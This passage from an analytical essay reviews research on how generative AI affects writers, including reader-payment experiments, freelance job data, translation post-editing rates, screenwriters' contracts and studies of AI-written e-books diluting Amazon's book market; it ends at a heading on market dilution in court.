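Participants first read a short biography of Jason Brown, an acclaimed short-story writer. They then began an unpublished story described as "representative of Jason Brown's writing", which GPT-4 had actually written. It is about a professor who is struggling to finish a novel and receives an email from a student who has used AI for an assignment. Half the participants learned that ChatGPT had written the story, while the other half still believed it was Brown's. The story broke off just as the professor began to reply, and the researchers asked participants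 what they would give to read the end.

Participants had a bonus of 50 cents and could offer any part of it. They could also offer up to six minutes of work copying out text. Simply asking for a price would invite people to bargain, so Abel and Johnson used a procedure that economists call the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method:

1. The participant states the most she would pay, say 20 cents.
2. The researchers draw a price at random.
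3. If the price is 20 cents or less, she reads the ending and pays the price drawn, not the amount she named.
4. If the price is higher, she keeps her bonus and doesn't see the ending.

Her answer decides whether she buys the ending, but not the price. Suppose the ending is worth 20 cents to her. If she says 10 and the price turns out to be 15, she misses a bargain. If she says 30 and the price is 25, she pays 5 cents more than it is worth to her. She therefore does best by answering truthfully, and the same logic applies to minutes of work.

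Readers who thought a machine had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower overall. They found it less authentic, less atmospheric, less deserving of a place in a top literary journal and more predictable, although both groups read the same text. Yet the two groups' offers were almost the same. The average amount of money offered differed by 0.2 cents, or about 1 percent, and the average minutes of work by under 2 percent. Reading time, which the researchers recorded without telling anyone, was about 2 percent shorter among readers given the AI label, a difference that was also well within what chance could produce.

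After making their offers, participants said whether a different author would have changed them. About 37 percent said they would have paid more for a human's story, and 1.5 percent said they would have paid more for an AI's. Most of those who favoured humans said human writing means more, and nearly two thirds said they cared about writers' livelihoods. Among those who favoured humans, the people who saw the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than those who saw Brown's name, but offered about as much money and work.

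The payment test was too imprecise to establish that readers said one thing and did another. In the experiment as a whole, a rating one standard deviation higher went with an offer 4.8 cents higher. If that link were causal, a drop of 0.28 standard deviations in ratings should have lowered offers by about 1.3 cents. The reported statistics imply a margin of error of roughly 2 cents in either direction, so the test could have missed a fall in offers that exactly matched the fall in ratings. It does rule out a large drop in what readers would pay.

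Raj, Berg and Seamans had tried a simpler test of the same kind in one of their 16 experiments. They let 864 readers give up a 10-cent bonus to read another writing sample, and the AI label had no reliable effect on how many did. Here too, what readers said and what they did conflict less than it first appears, because in that experiment an AI label without further description had no reliable effect on the story's appeal either.

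### From an ending to a book

Participants had been paid to read the first half of the story, and by then their wish to find out whether the professor uses AI himself could easily outweigh any feeling about who wrote it. A bookshop customer hasn't read enough to be curious, so if she minds machine authorship, she will probably put the book back. Abel and Johnson acknowledge this problem and offer reading time as a partial answer, since participants knew the author from the first line. But reading was part of the paid task, and participants couldn't pick a different story.

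The offers were also tiny, averaging about 18 cents out of money that participants had received minutes before. A novel costs far more and takes many hours to read, so even a small doubt about the author could have a larger effect on the decision to buy. Other people can also see what someone buys. Abel and Johnson note that people may pay extra for human work partly to show others what they value, which is impossible in a private online survey. A machine-written novel might therefore sell reasonably well for e-readers but badly as a gift.

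The most important difference is that a shopper compares books, whereas each participant in these experiments saw one author's label and decided what to offer. Suppose a reader would pay up to $8 for a human's thriller and 6 percent less, $7.52, for an equally good one by a machine. If both cost $5, she buys the human's book because it leaves her 48 cents better off. A preference too small to show up in Abel and Johnson's experiment would then decide every sale. But if the machine's book costs $4, she buys that one, and the penalty doesn't change her choice. The example assumes that a 6 percent drop in ratings means a 6 percent drop in what people would pay, which nobody has shown.

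If the assumption is even roughly right, the evidence supports the premise that buyers will knowingly accept machine-written text, at least for the average buyer and when the text is clearly cheaper. The evidence is more hopeful for human writers when prices are equal, and among the minority of readers who care a great deal about whether a person wrote the text. Abel and Johnson compare such readers to people who pay more for handmade goods that work no better than factory-made ones. They also noted in January 2025 that online retailers had begun to require labels for AI-generated books, and that nobody had yet studied how the labels affected sales.

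## The earnings of people who write for hire

Copywriters, editors and translators have to satisfy clients, who may not care how readers feel about machine authors. Clients decide whether to accept machine-written text in place of a person's, and whether to order more when prices fall. Their spending is therefore evidence for or against two premises of the pessimists' argument.

### Hours, prices and orders

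Suppose a writing tool cuts the time a copywriter needs for a brochure from 10 hours to 6. Her competitors have the same tool, so the price of a brochure also falls by 40 percent, and she earns as much per hour as before. How many hours of work she gets depends on the elasticity of demand, *e*, which measures how strongly clients respond to price. When the price falls to 0.6 of its old level, orders grow by a factor of 0.6⁻ᵉ, so:

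total hours = hours per piece × pieces = 0.6 × 0.6⁻ᵉ = 0.6¹⁻ᵉ

| Elasticity (*e*) | Pieces ordered | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% more | 23% fewer |
| 1 | 67% more | No change |
| 1.5 | 115% more | 29% more |

Since hourly pay stays the same, writers' total income changes by the same percentage as their hours. The optimists who cite Jevons implicitly assume that *e* is above 1.

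The example assumes that every order still goes to a writer. If clients use the tool themselves for some of the work, writers lose those hours too. With an elasticity of 1.5, writers would have to keep about 77 percent of the orders to work as many hours as before. The example also assumes that prices fall only in proportion to the time saved, but some translators have seen their prices fall further.

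### The first studies of freelancers

Counting jobs before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would be a poor measure of its effect, because demand for other kinds of freelance work also fell around then. Economists often handle this with difference-in-differences. They take the change in a group that the technology affects and subtract the change in a group that it hardly affects. The result is the estimated effect, provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

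Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, applied this method to job posts on a large freelance platform between July 2021 and July 2023. They compared writing jobs, including proofreading, ghostwriting and editing, with three kinds of "manual-intensive" work: data entry, video services and audio services. Averages in a 2024 draft by Demirci and colleagues roughly illustrate the calculation. After ChatGPT's release, writing posts fell to about 61.3 percent of their earlier level and manual posts to about 88.1 percent. Because the study uses logarithms, the calculation divides these figures instead of subtracting them. Dividing 0.613 by 0.881 gives 0.70, so there were about 30 percent fewer writing posts than if they had fallen by the same proportion as manual posts. The draft's full estimate is 30.37 percent.

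The size of this drop depends on which kind of work writing is compared with. The same averages give a drop of about 22 percent relative to data entry alone and about 34 percent relative to video services alone, because data entry posts fell more than video or audio posts. ChatGPT may have replaced some data entry too, which would make the 22 percent figure too low. Posts also fell further for the kinds of work that people more often searched for on Google together with "ChatGPT", which suggests that ChatGPT caused the drop.

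*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) tracks freelancers rather than job posts. It uses the work histories from January 2022 to April 2023 of about 79,000 people on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers for short jobs. After ChatGPT's release, people offering writing, proofreading and copy-editing had 2 percent fewer jobs a month and 5.2 percent lower monthly earnings than people in less affected occupations.

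A good reputation did not protect freelancers. In the 2023 version of the paper, Hui and colleagues tried six measures of a freelancer's quality, such as past earnings and client ratings. The better freelancers had larger job losses on all six, but only two of the differences were statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, the researchers' summary for a general audience, says more firmly that the best freelancers lost most. There is good evidence that they fared no better than others, but weaker evidence that they fared worse.

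### Why one study found 2 percent and the other 30

Much of the gap comes from how the Upwork study treats months without work. Most freelancers on the site start no job in a typical month, and the study averages over all of them, using a function similar to the logarithm but defined at zero. Suppose 12 out of 100 writers get one job each in one month, and only 11 do the next. The number of jobs has fallen by 8 percent. But the study's scale counts one job as 0.88 and no job as 0, so the average over all 100 writers falls by 0.0088, which looks like a drop of 0.9 percent.

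The paper's more detailed results imply a larger loss than the 2 percent that people usually quote. Hui and colleagues estimate that a writer's chance of starting any job in a given month fell by about 10 percent, and that those who still found work took 4.7 percent fewer jobs. Multiplying 0.90 by 0.953 gives 0.86, so writers apparently got about 14 percent fewer jobs in all. This figure is rough, but it is probably a better guide to the lost work.

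The studies also measured different things. In the data of Demirci and colleagues, as few as a quarter of job posts led to a hire. If most of the posts that disappeared would have gone unfilled anyway, hiring fell less than posting did. The Upwork study also left out anyone who had closed their account by April 2023, which would hide some of the worst losses. It ended three months before the study by Demirci and colleagues, while the effect was still growing. These differences could plausibly explain the gap between 14 and 30 percent.

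The fall in posts is also informative about what clients were doing. In the brochure example, cheaper writing always brings in more orders, whatever the elasticity. If clients had simply been hiring faster writers at lower prices, posts should have gone up. Many clients must instead have stopped hiring writers for some jobs, presumably because they now used ChatGPT themselves. Zhu, writing for Imperial College London, mentions ghostwriters in Kenya who used to write essays for American students and lost much of this work within months. (Few people will mourn that particular trade, but its writers did depend on it.)

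Demirci and colleagues found that the remaining jobs were more complex, paid slightly more, and had more freelancers competing for them. Zhu suspects that AI replaced the simple jobs first. Losing those jobs can raise average pay per job while writers as a group earn less. For example, if clients used to post ten jobs at $50 and ten at $200, and the $50 jobs disappear, average pay rises from $125 to $200 while total pay falls by 20 percent.

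### Translators lost while web developers gained

Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs*, found that translators' work and earnings on a popular freelancing platform fell significantly after ChatGPT's release, while those of web developers rose. Eleven other kinds of work showed a similar pattern, with losses where the job was mostly producing text, as in writing, and gains where it involved more problem-solving.

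Their explanation is that better AI does two things at once. It lowers a freelancer's cost of doing a job, and it shrinks the market because some clients no longer need a freelancer. In the textbook version of the model they build on, *n* competing freelancers each earn:

profit = ((*A* − *c*) / (*n* + 1))²

Here *A* is the most that any client would pay for a job, and *c* is the value of the time and effort the freelancer puts into it. Suppose *A* is 100 and *c* is 40, a gap of 60. A first AI model lowers *c* to 30 and *A* to 95. The gap widens to 65, and profit rises by 17 percent. A better model then lowers *c* to 25 but *A* to 80. The gap shrinks to 55, and profit ends up 16 percent below its original level. Qiao and colleagues call the point where profit starts to fall the inflection point, and argue that once an occupation has passed it, further AI progress only does more harm.

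The team tested this by comparing the effects of ChatGPT's first version with those of GPT-4, released in March 2023. Some kinds of work went from gains to losses, and none went from losses to gains, as the theory predicts. But two releases less than four months apart are weak evidence for a general rule about occupations. The results on programming also conflict with those of Demirci and colleagues, who found about 21 percent fewer job posts for software and web development. The two teams may have studied different platforms, and the developers who do get hired could be getting more work even as posts fall. The early studies agree about text, and their findings fit the forecasts by Davies and Read that routine commercial writing would suffer first.

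### Freelance work up to 2026

More recent data cover freelance work as a whole, so they are only indirect evidence about writers. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, the spending-management company where Stevens works, to track firms that were buying from freelance platforms in early 2022. The platforms' share of these firms' total spending fell from 0.66 percent in late 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the firms that used the platforms in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

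Some of that decline would have happened without AI, because firms picked for having hired freelancers in one year won't all need them a few years later. Stevens tries to isolate AI's effect by comparing firms that had relied heavily on freelancers with firms that had used them less. The heaviest users added about 3 cents of AI spending for each dollar they cut from freelance platforms, and the next group added about 30 cents. But heavy users also had more freelance spending to cut, so the comparison only partly solves the problem. The study is reasonable evidence that firms moved away from freelancers, but much weaker evidence about how much of the move AI caused.

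In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) used 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026 to study what clients now look for when they hire. They trained a program to predict how many contracts each of 49,610 freelancers would get, and measured how much each kind of information improved the predictions. After ChatGPT's release, a freelancer's skills, credentials and reputation became about 7.8 percent less important in the job categories most exposed to AI, relative to a category with no exposure. Price became 1.1 percent more important, and clients shifted towards cheaper workers. The changes were largest at the end of the period.

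Siddiq and Zhang call this commoditization, meaning buyers treat different workers' output as roughly interchangeable. Commoditization would explain why good ratings gave Upwork's writers no protection in 2023. It also fits the model by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb in which AI replaces skill in carrying out a task. A client who thinks any freelancer with a chatbot will deliver about the same product page has little reason to pay for the one with the best reviews. This is consistent with the finding that the remaining jobs pay more, since clients can post harder jobs and still pick a cheaper person to do them.

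### Correcting a machine's translation

Translators have faced this kind of competition longer than other writers. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate became available as an app in 2010, and found that translator employment was lower where people used it more. Demirci and colleagues left translation out of their study because translation tools had already affected that work. Michigan Public (2024) reported in June that the "great AI massacre of translator jobs" still had not arrived.

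According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, the number of new translation projects on major online marketplaces fell by almost 50 percent in the two years after ChatGPT's release. This is a before-and-after comparison, so it includes the effects of anything else that was reducing freelance work.

The newsletter also reports that many agencies no longer pay people to translate from scratch. Instead, they pay freelancers to correct a program's translation, which the trade calls machine translation post-editing. Petr Čermoch, who subtitles television programmes in Czech, said that one big agency had paid $5 per minute of video for translation and paid $1.50 for post-editing. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts reported cuts of about 50 percent in per-word rates.

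To keep the same hourly pay, post-editors have to work twice as fast at half the rate, and more than three times as fast at Čermoch's new rate. If post-editing saves 40 percent of the time, as in the brochure example, a 50 percent rate cut lowers hourly pay by 17 percent, and Čermoch's cut lowers it by half. Some translators doubt that post-editing saves any time when they do it properly. Mark Rawson, who works between English and Chinese, says he has to check both texts line by line and finds this two or three times harder than translating.

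Many experienced translators told the newspaper that they refuse such work, and less experienced people are taking their place. Qiao and colleagues noticed in 2023 that experienced translators seemed more likely to leave the market. The newspaper also heard that more companies are starting to use the program's output without a human check. Buyers in this trade seem quite willing to accept text they know is machine-written.

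### Writers and translators with salaries

Employment figures show less damage than the freelance studies, and some show none. Slator reports that the United States had 78,300 jobs for interpreters and translators in 2023, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* reports 73,900 in 2025, a drop of about 6 percent. These figures include interpreters, who work with speech in hospitals and courtrooms, so translators alone may have lost more. The bureau still expects 2 percent growth by 2035, partly because it thinks computers cannot yet match human translators in most cases, although some agencies are dropping human checks of machine translations.

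The Financial Times finds that translators' share of American jobs is almost 20 percent below its peak, and that their typical wage is now below the average for the whole economy. Figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics seem to contradict the wage finding, with a median in May 2025 of $60,170 for interpreters and translators and $50,980 for all workers. Both can be true if the newspaper's average is a mean, because a few very high salaries raise the mean above the median. Neither set of pay figures includes freelancers.

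The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 151,200 jobs for writers and authors in 2022, and its *Careers in Reading* gives 150,700 for 2023. O*NET OnLine's *New York Employment Trends 27-3043.05* gives 135,400 for 2024, about 10 percent lower. The bureau prepares each count as the starting point for a new ten-year forecast, and counts from different editions may not be comparable, so the drop is not good evidence that ChatGPT reduced employment. Many writers are also self-employed, and it is hard to say how many people count as working writers in a given year. The 2024 edition forecast 4 percent growth over ten years. For media and communication workers as a whole, the bureau now forecasts no growth between 2025 and 2035.

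Studies of the wider economy have mostly found no overall loss of jobs. *AI is transforming job profiles* (idw, 2026) reports that a decade of progress in AI has had little or no effect on total employment, though it lists translators among the most exposed workers. *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms* (Feimi, Gathmann and colleagues, 2026) found that job advertisements in exposed occupations rose. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that newspapers' advertisements for writers and editors did not collapse. These results are reassuring about employment in general, but writers and translators are such a small part of the workforce that they could lose half their jobs without visibly changing the total.

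According to Stevens's summary of a 2025 study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in payroll records that employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell sharply for early-career workers relative to older workers. Employment of experienced workers stayed broadly stable, and wages changed little. The summary doesn't give separate results for writers.

Experience thus seems to have protected employees but not freelancers. One likely reason is that employees do more than produce text. The Brookings article points out that a salaried job combines writing with meetings, managing people and dealing with clients, and that employers can't renegotiate it every month. Freelancers often sell only a finished text, which is the easiest part of that job to replace. But firms that need less writing may also hire fewer junior writers, and a study of existing staff would take years to show this.

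### The screenwriters' contract

Translators lost income when agencies began to pay them only for correcting machine translations. Hollywood screenwriters saw a similar risk, since a studio could generate a script with AI and then pay a writer the lower fee for a rewrite. When they went on strike in 2023, their demands included limits on AI. According to Michigan Public (2023), 99 percent of the union members who voted approved the contract that followed.

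The 2023 contract allows AI, but a program can't count as a writer, and a studio must tell a writer if any material it hands over came from AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot make them use it. The most important rule for pay is that a machine's draft does not count as an earlier draft when the studio works out a writer's fee and credit. A screenwriter who turns a chatbot's script into a usable one is therefore paid as if there had been no script, whereas a subtitler who repairs a machine's translation gets $1.50 a minute instead of $5.

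The contract left open whether studios could license scripts as training data. Its successor, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030, keeps the earlier protections. It also requires a studio that licenses writers' work to train a generative AI system to notify the Writers Guild of America (WGA) in writing, and the union can then ask to discuss payment, according to Screen Daily. This gives writers a chance to negotiate but does not guarantee them a share. Most minimum fees rise by 1.5 percent in the first year and 3 percent in each of the next three, according to the WGA's summary. Members approved the deal with 90.38 percent of the vote (WGA, 2026).

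These terms protect the pay for each job but not the number of jobs. A studio can order half as many scripts without breaking any rule about AI. The union's president spoke of "industry contraction" when members approved the new contract. Most freelance copywriters and translators have no such contract, so a client who dislikes one person's terms can hire someone else.

### What novelists report

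Surveys of authors cover people whom the platform and payroll data miss, but they rely on self-reports. Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge surveyed 258 novelists in the UK in 2025. Thirty-nine percent said that generative AI had already reduced their income, and 51 percent expected it to eventually replace their work entirely.

The first figure depends heavily on who chose to answer. Novelists who have lost money to AI have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about it. If they were twice as likely to respond as other novelists, a result of 39 percent would mean that only about 24 percent of all novelists had lost income. The survey could also understate the losses if the worst-hit novelists had already given up writing and no longer saw such surveys. A larger sample would not correct either bias.

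The novelists also had to judge for themselves what caused any loss of income. A novelist's income can vary widely from year to year, depending on when a book comes out and whether it sells, and there was no comparison group to show what would have happened without AI. Many novelists also earn money from copywriting, editing or translation, so some of the lost income may have come from clients instead of book buyers. That part would belong to the same decline that the freelance studies found. Royalty and fee statements for the same novelists from before and after 2022 would help to separate lost book income from lost client income.

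## The market for books after machine-written titles arrived

Novelists who answer a survey can only guess why their income fell, but sales and ratings data can test those guesses because the data also cover other people's books. Two research teams have used such data from Amazon, which sells more than two thirds of the world's e-books. One found a small gain for readers and no drop in how much established authors publish. The other found that novels without any AI text earn less than they did in 2023. Both results are relevant to the premise that demand for text does not grow enough to absorb the extra supply.

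### Worse on average, better in the middle

Reimers and Waldfogel model what happens when AI multiplies the number of new books but lowers their average quality. They define quality as whatever leads people to choose a book, so a clumsily written thriller that sells well counts as high quality.

To see how the model works, suppose 1,000 new books come out in a month, and their quality follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. AI then triples the number of books to 3,000 a month and lowers their average quality to 45, while the spread stays the same.

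| Book | 1,000 releases, average 50 | 3,000 releases, average 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (median) book | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| 300th-best book | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| 100th-best book | 62.8 | 63.3 |
| 10th-best book | 73.3 | 72.1 |

The typical book and the 10th-best book get worse, the latter only slightly, but the 100th-best and 300th-best improve because there are three times as many attempts. When the average of a bell curve falls, the share of books above a given score shrinks proportionally more the higher that score is. The share scoring above 73.3 drops from 1 percent to about 0.24 percent, so the number of books that good falls from ten to seven, even though attempts rise from 1,000 to 3,000. The number scoring above 55.2 rises from 300 to about 460. This would benefit someone who reads two mysteries a week, but not someone who reads only the few best books of the year.

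### What Amazon's catalogue shows

Reimers and Waldfogel counted new books by searching Amazon for English-language e-books in 30 categories, month by month. Releases stayed near 100,000 a month from 2020 to mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. Travel grew fastest, with 9.1 times as many books in its busiest month of 2025 as in its busiest month of 2022.

Amazon disputes the total. According to an article quoted by FlowingData, the company said its internal numbers showed less growth but would not share them. Other records didn't show a surge at first either. American copyright registrations for books and other text hardly changed between 2020 and 2024, and the number of new ISBNs, the codes that identify published books, fell in 2024. But many self-publishing authors neither register copyright nor use ISBNs. The surge has since appeared in ISBN records, and *Generative AI floods and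 dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 38.7 percent rise in self-published American titles in 2025.

Reimers and Waldfogel ran previews of about 48,000 randomly chosen books through the detector Pangram, and counted a title as an AI book if Pangram flagged any of its preview. The share of AI books was close to zero through 2022, rose to 30 percent in 2023 and 45 percent in 2024, and passed 60 percent during 2025. The 2025 figure is roughly consistent with the growth from 100,000 to 300,000 books a month. If AI accounts for all of that growth, two thirds of the books in late 2025 should be AI books.

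Most of these books have few readers. Reimers and Waldfogel use the number of customer ratings as a stand-in for sales and adjust it for a book's age. They estimate that an AI book will collect 61 percent fewer ratings in its first six years than a human-written book from the same category and month. AI books also get lower star ratings and cost less than half as much on average.

Books containing AI text get fewer ratings than other books, and much of the gap comes from who uses AI. In eight smaller categories, more than 40 percent of recent books by new authors contained AI text, compared with about 10 percent of those by authors who had published before 2023. Among the established authors, the less successful were more likely to use it. For 2023, AI books had 89 percent fewer ratings than other books, but only 35 percent fewer when Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author.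 The gap has since narrowed, apparently because the models improved.

In categories where releases grew faster, the 200 most popular new books in a month did not improve, but lower-ranked books did, most clearly those below 600th place. This resembles the pattern in the invented example. The lower-ranked books do have readers. In the January 2026 version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that the 100th-ranked book in a category and month sells an average of about 2,300 copies over five years, and the 1,000th about 400. The medians are much lower, at 686 and 57 copies.

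### How much readers gained

Reimers and Waldfogel measure the benefit to readers as consumer surplus, the value people get from books beyond what they pay. Their calculation depends on how alike books are in readers' eyes, which they describe with a number σ between 0 and 1. When *n* books are equally good and reading takes up a small part of people's lives, the surplus is roughly proportional to:

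*n*^(1 − σ)

The parameter σ measures how closely books substitute for one another. If σ is 0, tripling the number of books triples the surplus. If σ is close to 1, the surplus hardly changes because a new book mostly replaces a nearly identical one. At the paper's value of 0.443, tripling the number of books multiplies the surplus by about 1.84. A drop in average quality offsets some of that gain.

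Their estimate of the gain has shrunk considerably as they revised the paper.

| Version | What it compares | Gain in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | A world where every book came from the conditions of 2023–25 with one where every book came from those of 2020–22 | 21% at actual release numbers, 53% if releases triple |
| NBER's summary, May 2026 | The same two worlds | 5% and 10% |
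| May 2026 revision | Each year's new books with and without the AI books | 0.4% for 2023, 3.3% for 2024, 7.2% for 2025 |

The January abstract put the long-run gain at "a quarter to a half". The latest abstract, under the new title *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), says AI books raised the surplus "only modestly".

Part of the change comes from using a different comparison. The January version attributed every difference between the two periods to AI, including any extra books that people wrote themselves. The May revision takes the books published in a given year and removes those in which Pangram detected AI. But this cannot explain the whole change, because NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) keeps the old comparison and still reports much smaller gains, without saying why.

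The 7.2 percent figure is the best of these because it rests on direct detection, but it could easily be off by a factor of two. With other plausible values of σ, the gain for 2025 ranges from 3.2 to 9.8 percent. This gain also applies only to books published that year. Readers still have all the older books, so their overall percentage gain from AI is smaller. The calculation also assumes that the human-written books would have been the same without AI, so it leaves out any loss to readers from authors who stopped writing because of AI.

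It also leaves out the time people spend finding something to read. The blog Conversable Economist accepts that more choice among middling books is a modest gain for society, provided that people can ignore the bad ones with little effort. The blogger reads a lot of mysteries, admits that many are middling, and thinks AI could have improved some of them. The gain may well be real for a reader like that, but it could disappear for someone who has to open four bad samples before finding a decent book.

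### A fifth of the novels and a ninth of the money

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, including all three researchers behind the study of fifty authors, examined how machine-written books affected sales of other books. They drew a random sample of self-published e-books in genres such as romance, fantasy and crime, released between January 2023 and March 2026, and matched 14,419 of them to daily sales records from one of the five largest publishers. They then ran the full text of each book through Pangram and classed a book as having substantial AI text if Pangram flagged more than 25 percent of it.

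| Group | Share of titles | Share of revenue around launch |
|---|---|---|
| No AI text | 62.9% | 72.5% |
| Light AI text (up to 25%) | 17.1% | 16.2% |
| Substantial AI text | 20.0% | 11.3% |

The average book with substantial AI text earned about half as much as the average book with none, based on each group's share of revenue divided by its share of titles. That is poor for a novel, but good for a book that may have taken only a few days to make.

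The 20 percent share and the finding that more than half of new e-books in 2025 contain AI text come from very different samples. Reimers and Waldfogel included travel guides and computer manuals, where AI text is most common, and counted any book with a flagged preview. Chakrabarty and colleagues studied only genre fiction and left out titles with almost no sales.

These books' share of sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The sample leaves out novels published before 2023, nearly all of which were written by people, and includes almost none from traditional publishers, so the 20 percent figure doesn't apply to genre fiction sales as a whole.

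Buyers mostly did not know whether a book contained machine-written text, because none of the 14,419 books disclosed it. Amazon requires authors to tell the company about AI-generated content but does not pass this information on to customers. The sales therefore show that many buyers accept machine-written novels unknowingly, but not whether the same people would have bought them with a label on the cover.

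### Did the new books dilute the market?

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that genre fiction has suffered market dilution, with the number of books growing faster than demand. In their sample, 19.2 times as many books sold at least one copy in the first quarter of 2026 as in the first quarter of 2023, but total revenue was only 8.9 times as high, so revenue per selling book fell by 54 percent.

These multiples are weak evidence because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. Every book in the first quarter was new, and any sample built this way will accumulate older, slower-selling titles over time, with or without AI.

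Suppose authors release 100 novels every quarter and never use AI. Each novel earns $1,000 in its first quarter and half as much in each quarter after that, but still sells at least one copy a quarter. In the first quarter of the sample, 100 books earn $100,000. In the thirteenth, 1,300 books earn about $200,000. Revenue per book has fallen by 85 percent, even though nothing in the market has changed. In the real sample it fell by less, 54 percent. The sample's revenue growth also doesn't measure the market's growth, because the sample leaves out the older books on which readers were spending most of their money in early 2023.

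A second comparison avoids this problem by measuring every book at the same age. Chakrabarty and colleagues added up what each book earned from advance orders and in roughly its first three months on sale, then compared books released in 2023 with those released in 2025. Revenue per selling book fell in six of the eight genres. For books with no AI text, it fell in seven of the eight, so the decline can't be due only to poorly selling AI books lowering the average.

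This is much better evidence that human-written genre novels were earning less by 2025, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the decline. The data contain no books from before ChatGPT, so they can't show whether earnings were already falling. Revenue per book also rose in 2024 for all three groups before it fell, which is odd if a growing number of AI books was pushing it down all along. A few bestsellers can also dominate the average in a small genre, and the smallest, science fiction, has only about 450 books in the sample.

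Chance alone does not explain the seven declines very well. If each genre moved independently and were as likely to rise as to fall, at least seven of eight would fall only about 4 percent of the time. But genres share readers and the same bookshop, so a general slump could easily have hit most of them together.

Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that one exception counts against a general slump. In the group that combines fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where AI text arrived latest and was least common, revenue per book rose by 35 percent among books with no AI text. This fits their explanation, but it is only one group of genres, and a fashion for fantasy would produce the same result.

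The team also found that books with no AI text held about 88 percent of the top 25 places in the genres and months with the least AI, and about 63 percent in those with the most. Some of that difference is automatic, because when a larger share of books contain AI text, such books will take more of the top places even if readers choose at random. The team ranked only the books in its own sample, so Amazon's real bestseller lists may look different.

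Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, may make competition harder for human authors. Subscribers pay about $12 a month and can borrow any book in the programme at no extra charge. In genres where more books were available this way, the sales lead of books with no AI text over those with substantial AI text was 8.5 percentage points smaller. Subscribers lose little by trying an unfamiliar author, and those who slightly prefer human writing can't act on that preference when no book is labelled.

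The evidence makes some dilution in self-published genre fiction likely, but its size remains uncertain. A sample that began in 2019 would be far more convincing, because researchers could follow the earnings of new novels through the years before ChatGPT and see whether those earnings began to fall as AI books arrived.

### Why established authors can publish more and earn less

Reimers and Waldfogel conclude that AI has not displaced authors who were already publishing before language models spread. After adjusting for how long each author had been publishing, they found that the number of books these authors released rose from 2024 on. According to the latest abstract, these authors' output of books without AI stayed stable, which suggests that the increase came from books written partly with AI.

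An author's output can rise while her revenue per book falls. Suppose a romance writer used to publish two novels a year that earned $5,000 each, and now publishes three that earn $3,000 each. Her output has risen by half, but her income has dropped from $10,000 to $9,000. Reimers and Waldfogel would describe her as more productive, while Chakrabarty and colleagues would describe the lower revenue per book as dilution. Neither team measured authors' annual earnings, which is what the novelists who reported lost income were describing.

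The papers are harder to reconcile on how individual human-written books are doing. Reimers and Waldfogel find that the number of ratings per human-written book held steady through 2025, while Chakrabarty and colleagues find that revenue per book fell. Revenue in the sales data grew more than the number of copies sold, so the average price seems to have gone up. That makes it less likely that books kept their readers but earned less because of price cuts.

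A more likely explanation is that the papers cover different books. The ratings come from all 30 categories, so an average that includes law and cookery could hide a decline in romance or crime. The group with no AI text also includes both established novelists and beginners. If more beginners published their first novels in 2025, average revenue could fall without established authors losing readers.

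### Coral Hart's two hundred novels

Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times report that an author known as Coral Hart released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in one year and sold about 50,000 copies. That is about one novel every two days, with average sales of about 250 copies per novel.

Few people could live on sales of 250 copies per book if they wrote the books themselves. At an assumed royalty of $2 a copy, an author who publishes two such novels a year makes $1,000, while Hart would make $100,000. Because machine-written text costs little to produce, novels that sell very badly can still be worth publishing, and the supply can keep growing even when sales per book are too low for an ordinary novelist to continue. Amazon has limited authors to three new books a day since 2023, but that still allows more than 1,000 a year.

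Volume doesn't guarantee readers. Reimers and Waldfogel mention an author with 456 titles in their data, which had collected 37 ratings between them. The most successful producers of AI books in the genre-fiction study didn't all rely on volume either. The highest-earning name brought in $1.7 million from eight titles, and a single book sold 80,431 copies, more than Hart's entire list. (The revenue figures are what customers spent, before Amazon's share. They may also be too high, because the data do not separate Kindle Unlimited reading from purchases.)

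The number of authors who work like Hart is unclear. Of the 385 who released more books with substantial AI text after their first, 287 published more per month than before. But authors who keep publishing are bound to look productive, and only 311 of all 824 authors the team followed from their first such book increased their output. The data also treat every pen name as a separate author, so Hart would appear as 21 authors with moderate output.

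### Images show heavier displacement

Goldberg and Lam found that generative AI brought more sellers and more variety to a large online marketplace for stock images, but sharply reduced the output of images made without AI. Reimers and Waldfogel contrast this result with their own finding on established authors. They note that the study tracked images rather than artists, so some of the apparent displacement could be artists who switched to AI.

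*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) reports that illustrations on Pixiv, a site where illustrators share their work, received fewer bookmarks after an AI image generator launched. Artists who drew characters from series with more AI images, such as Pokémon, cut their uploads more. They also began to avoid tags common on AI images and to draw characters from a wider range of series.

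Images may be easier to replace than novels. Someone who needs a picture of a handshake for a company website can see the whole product at a glance and probably doesn't care who made it. A novel takes hours to judge, so many readers stay with authors they already like, which should protect established novelists more than new novelists or stock photographers. But image generators were also good enough to compete before language models could write a whole book, so the market for novels may just be a few years behind.

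### Market dilution in court

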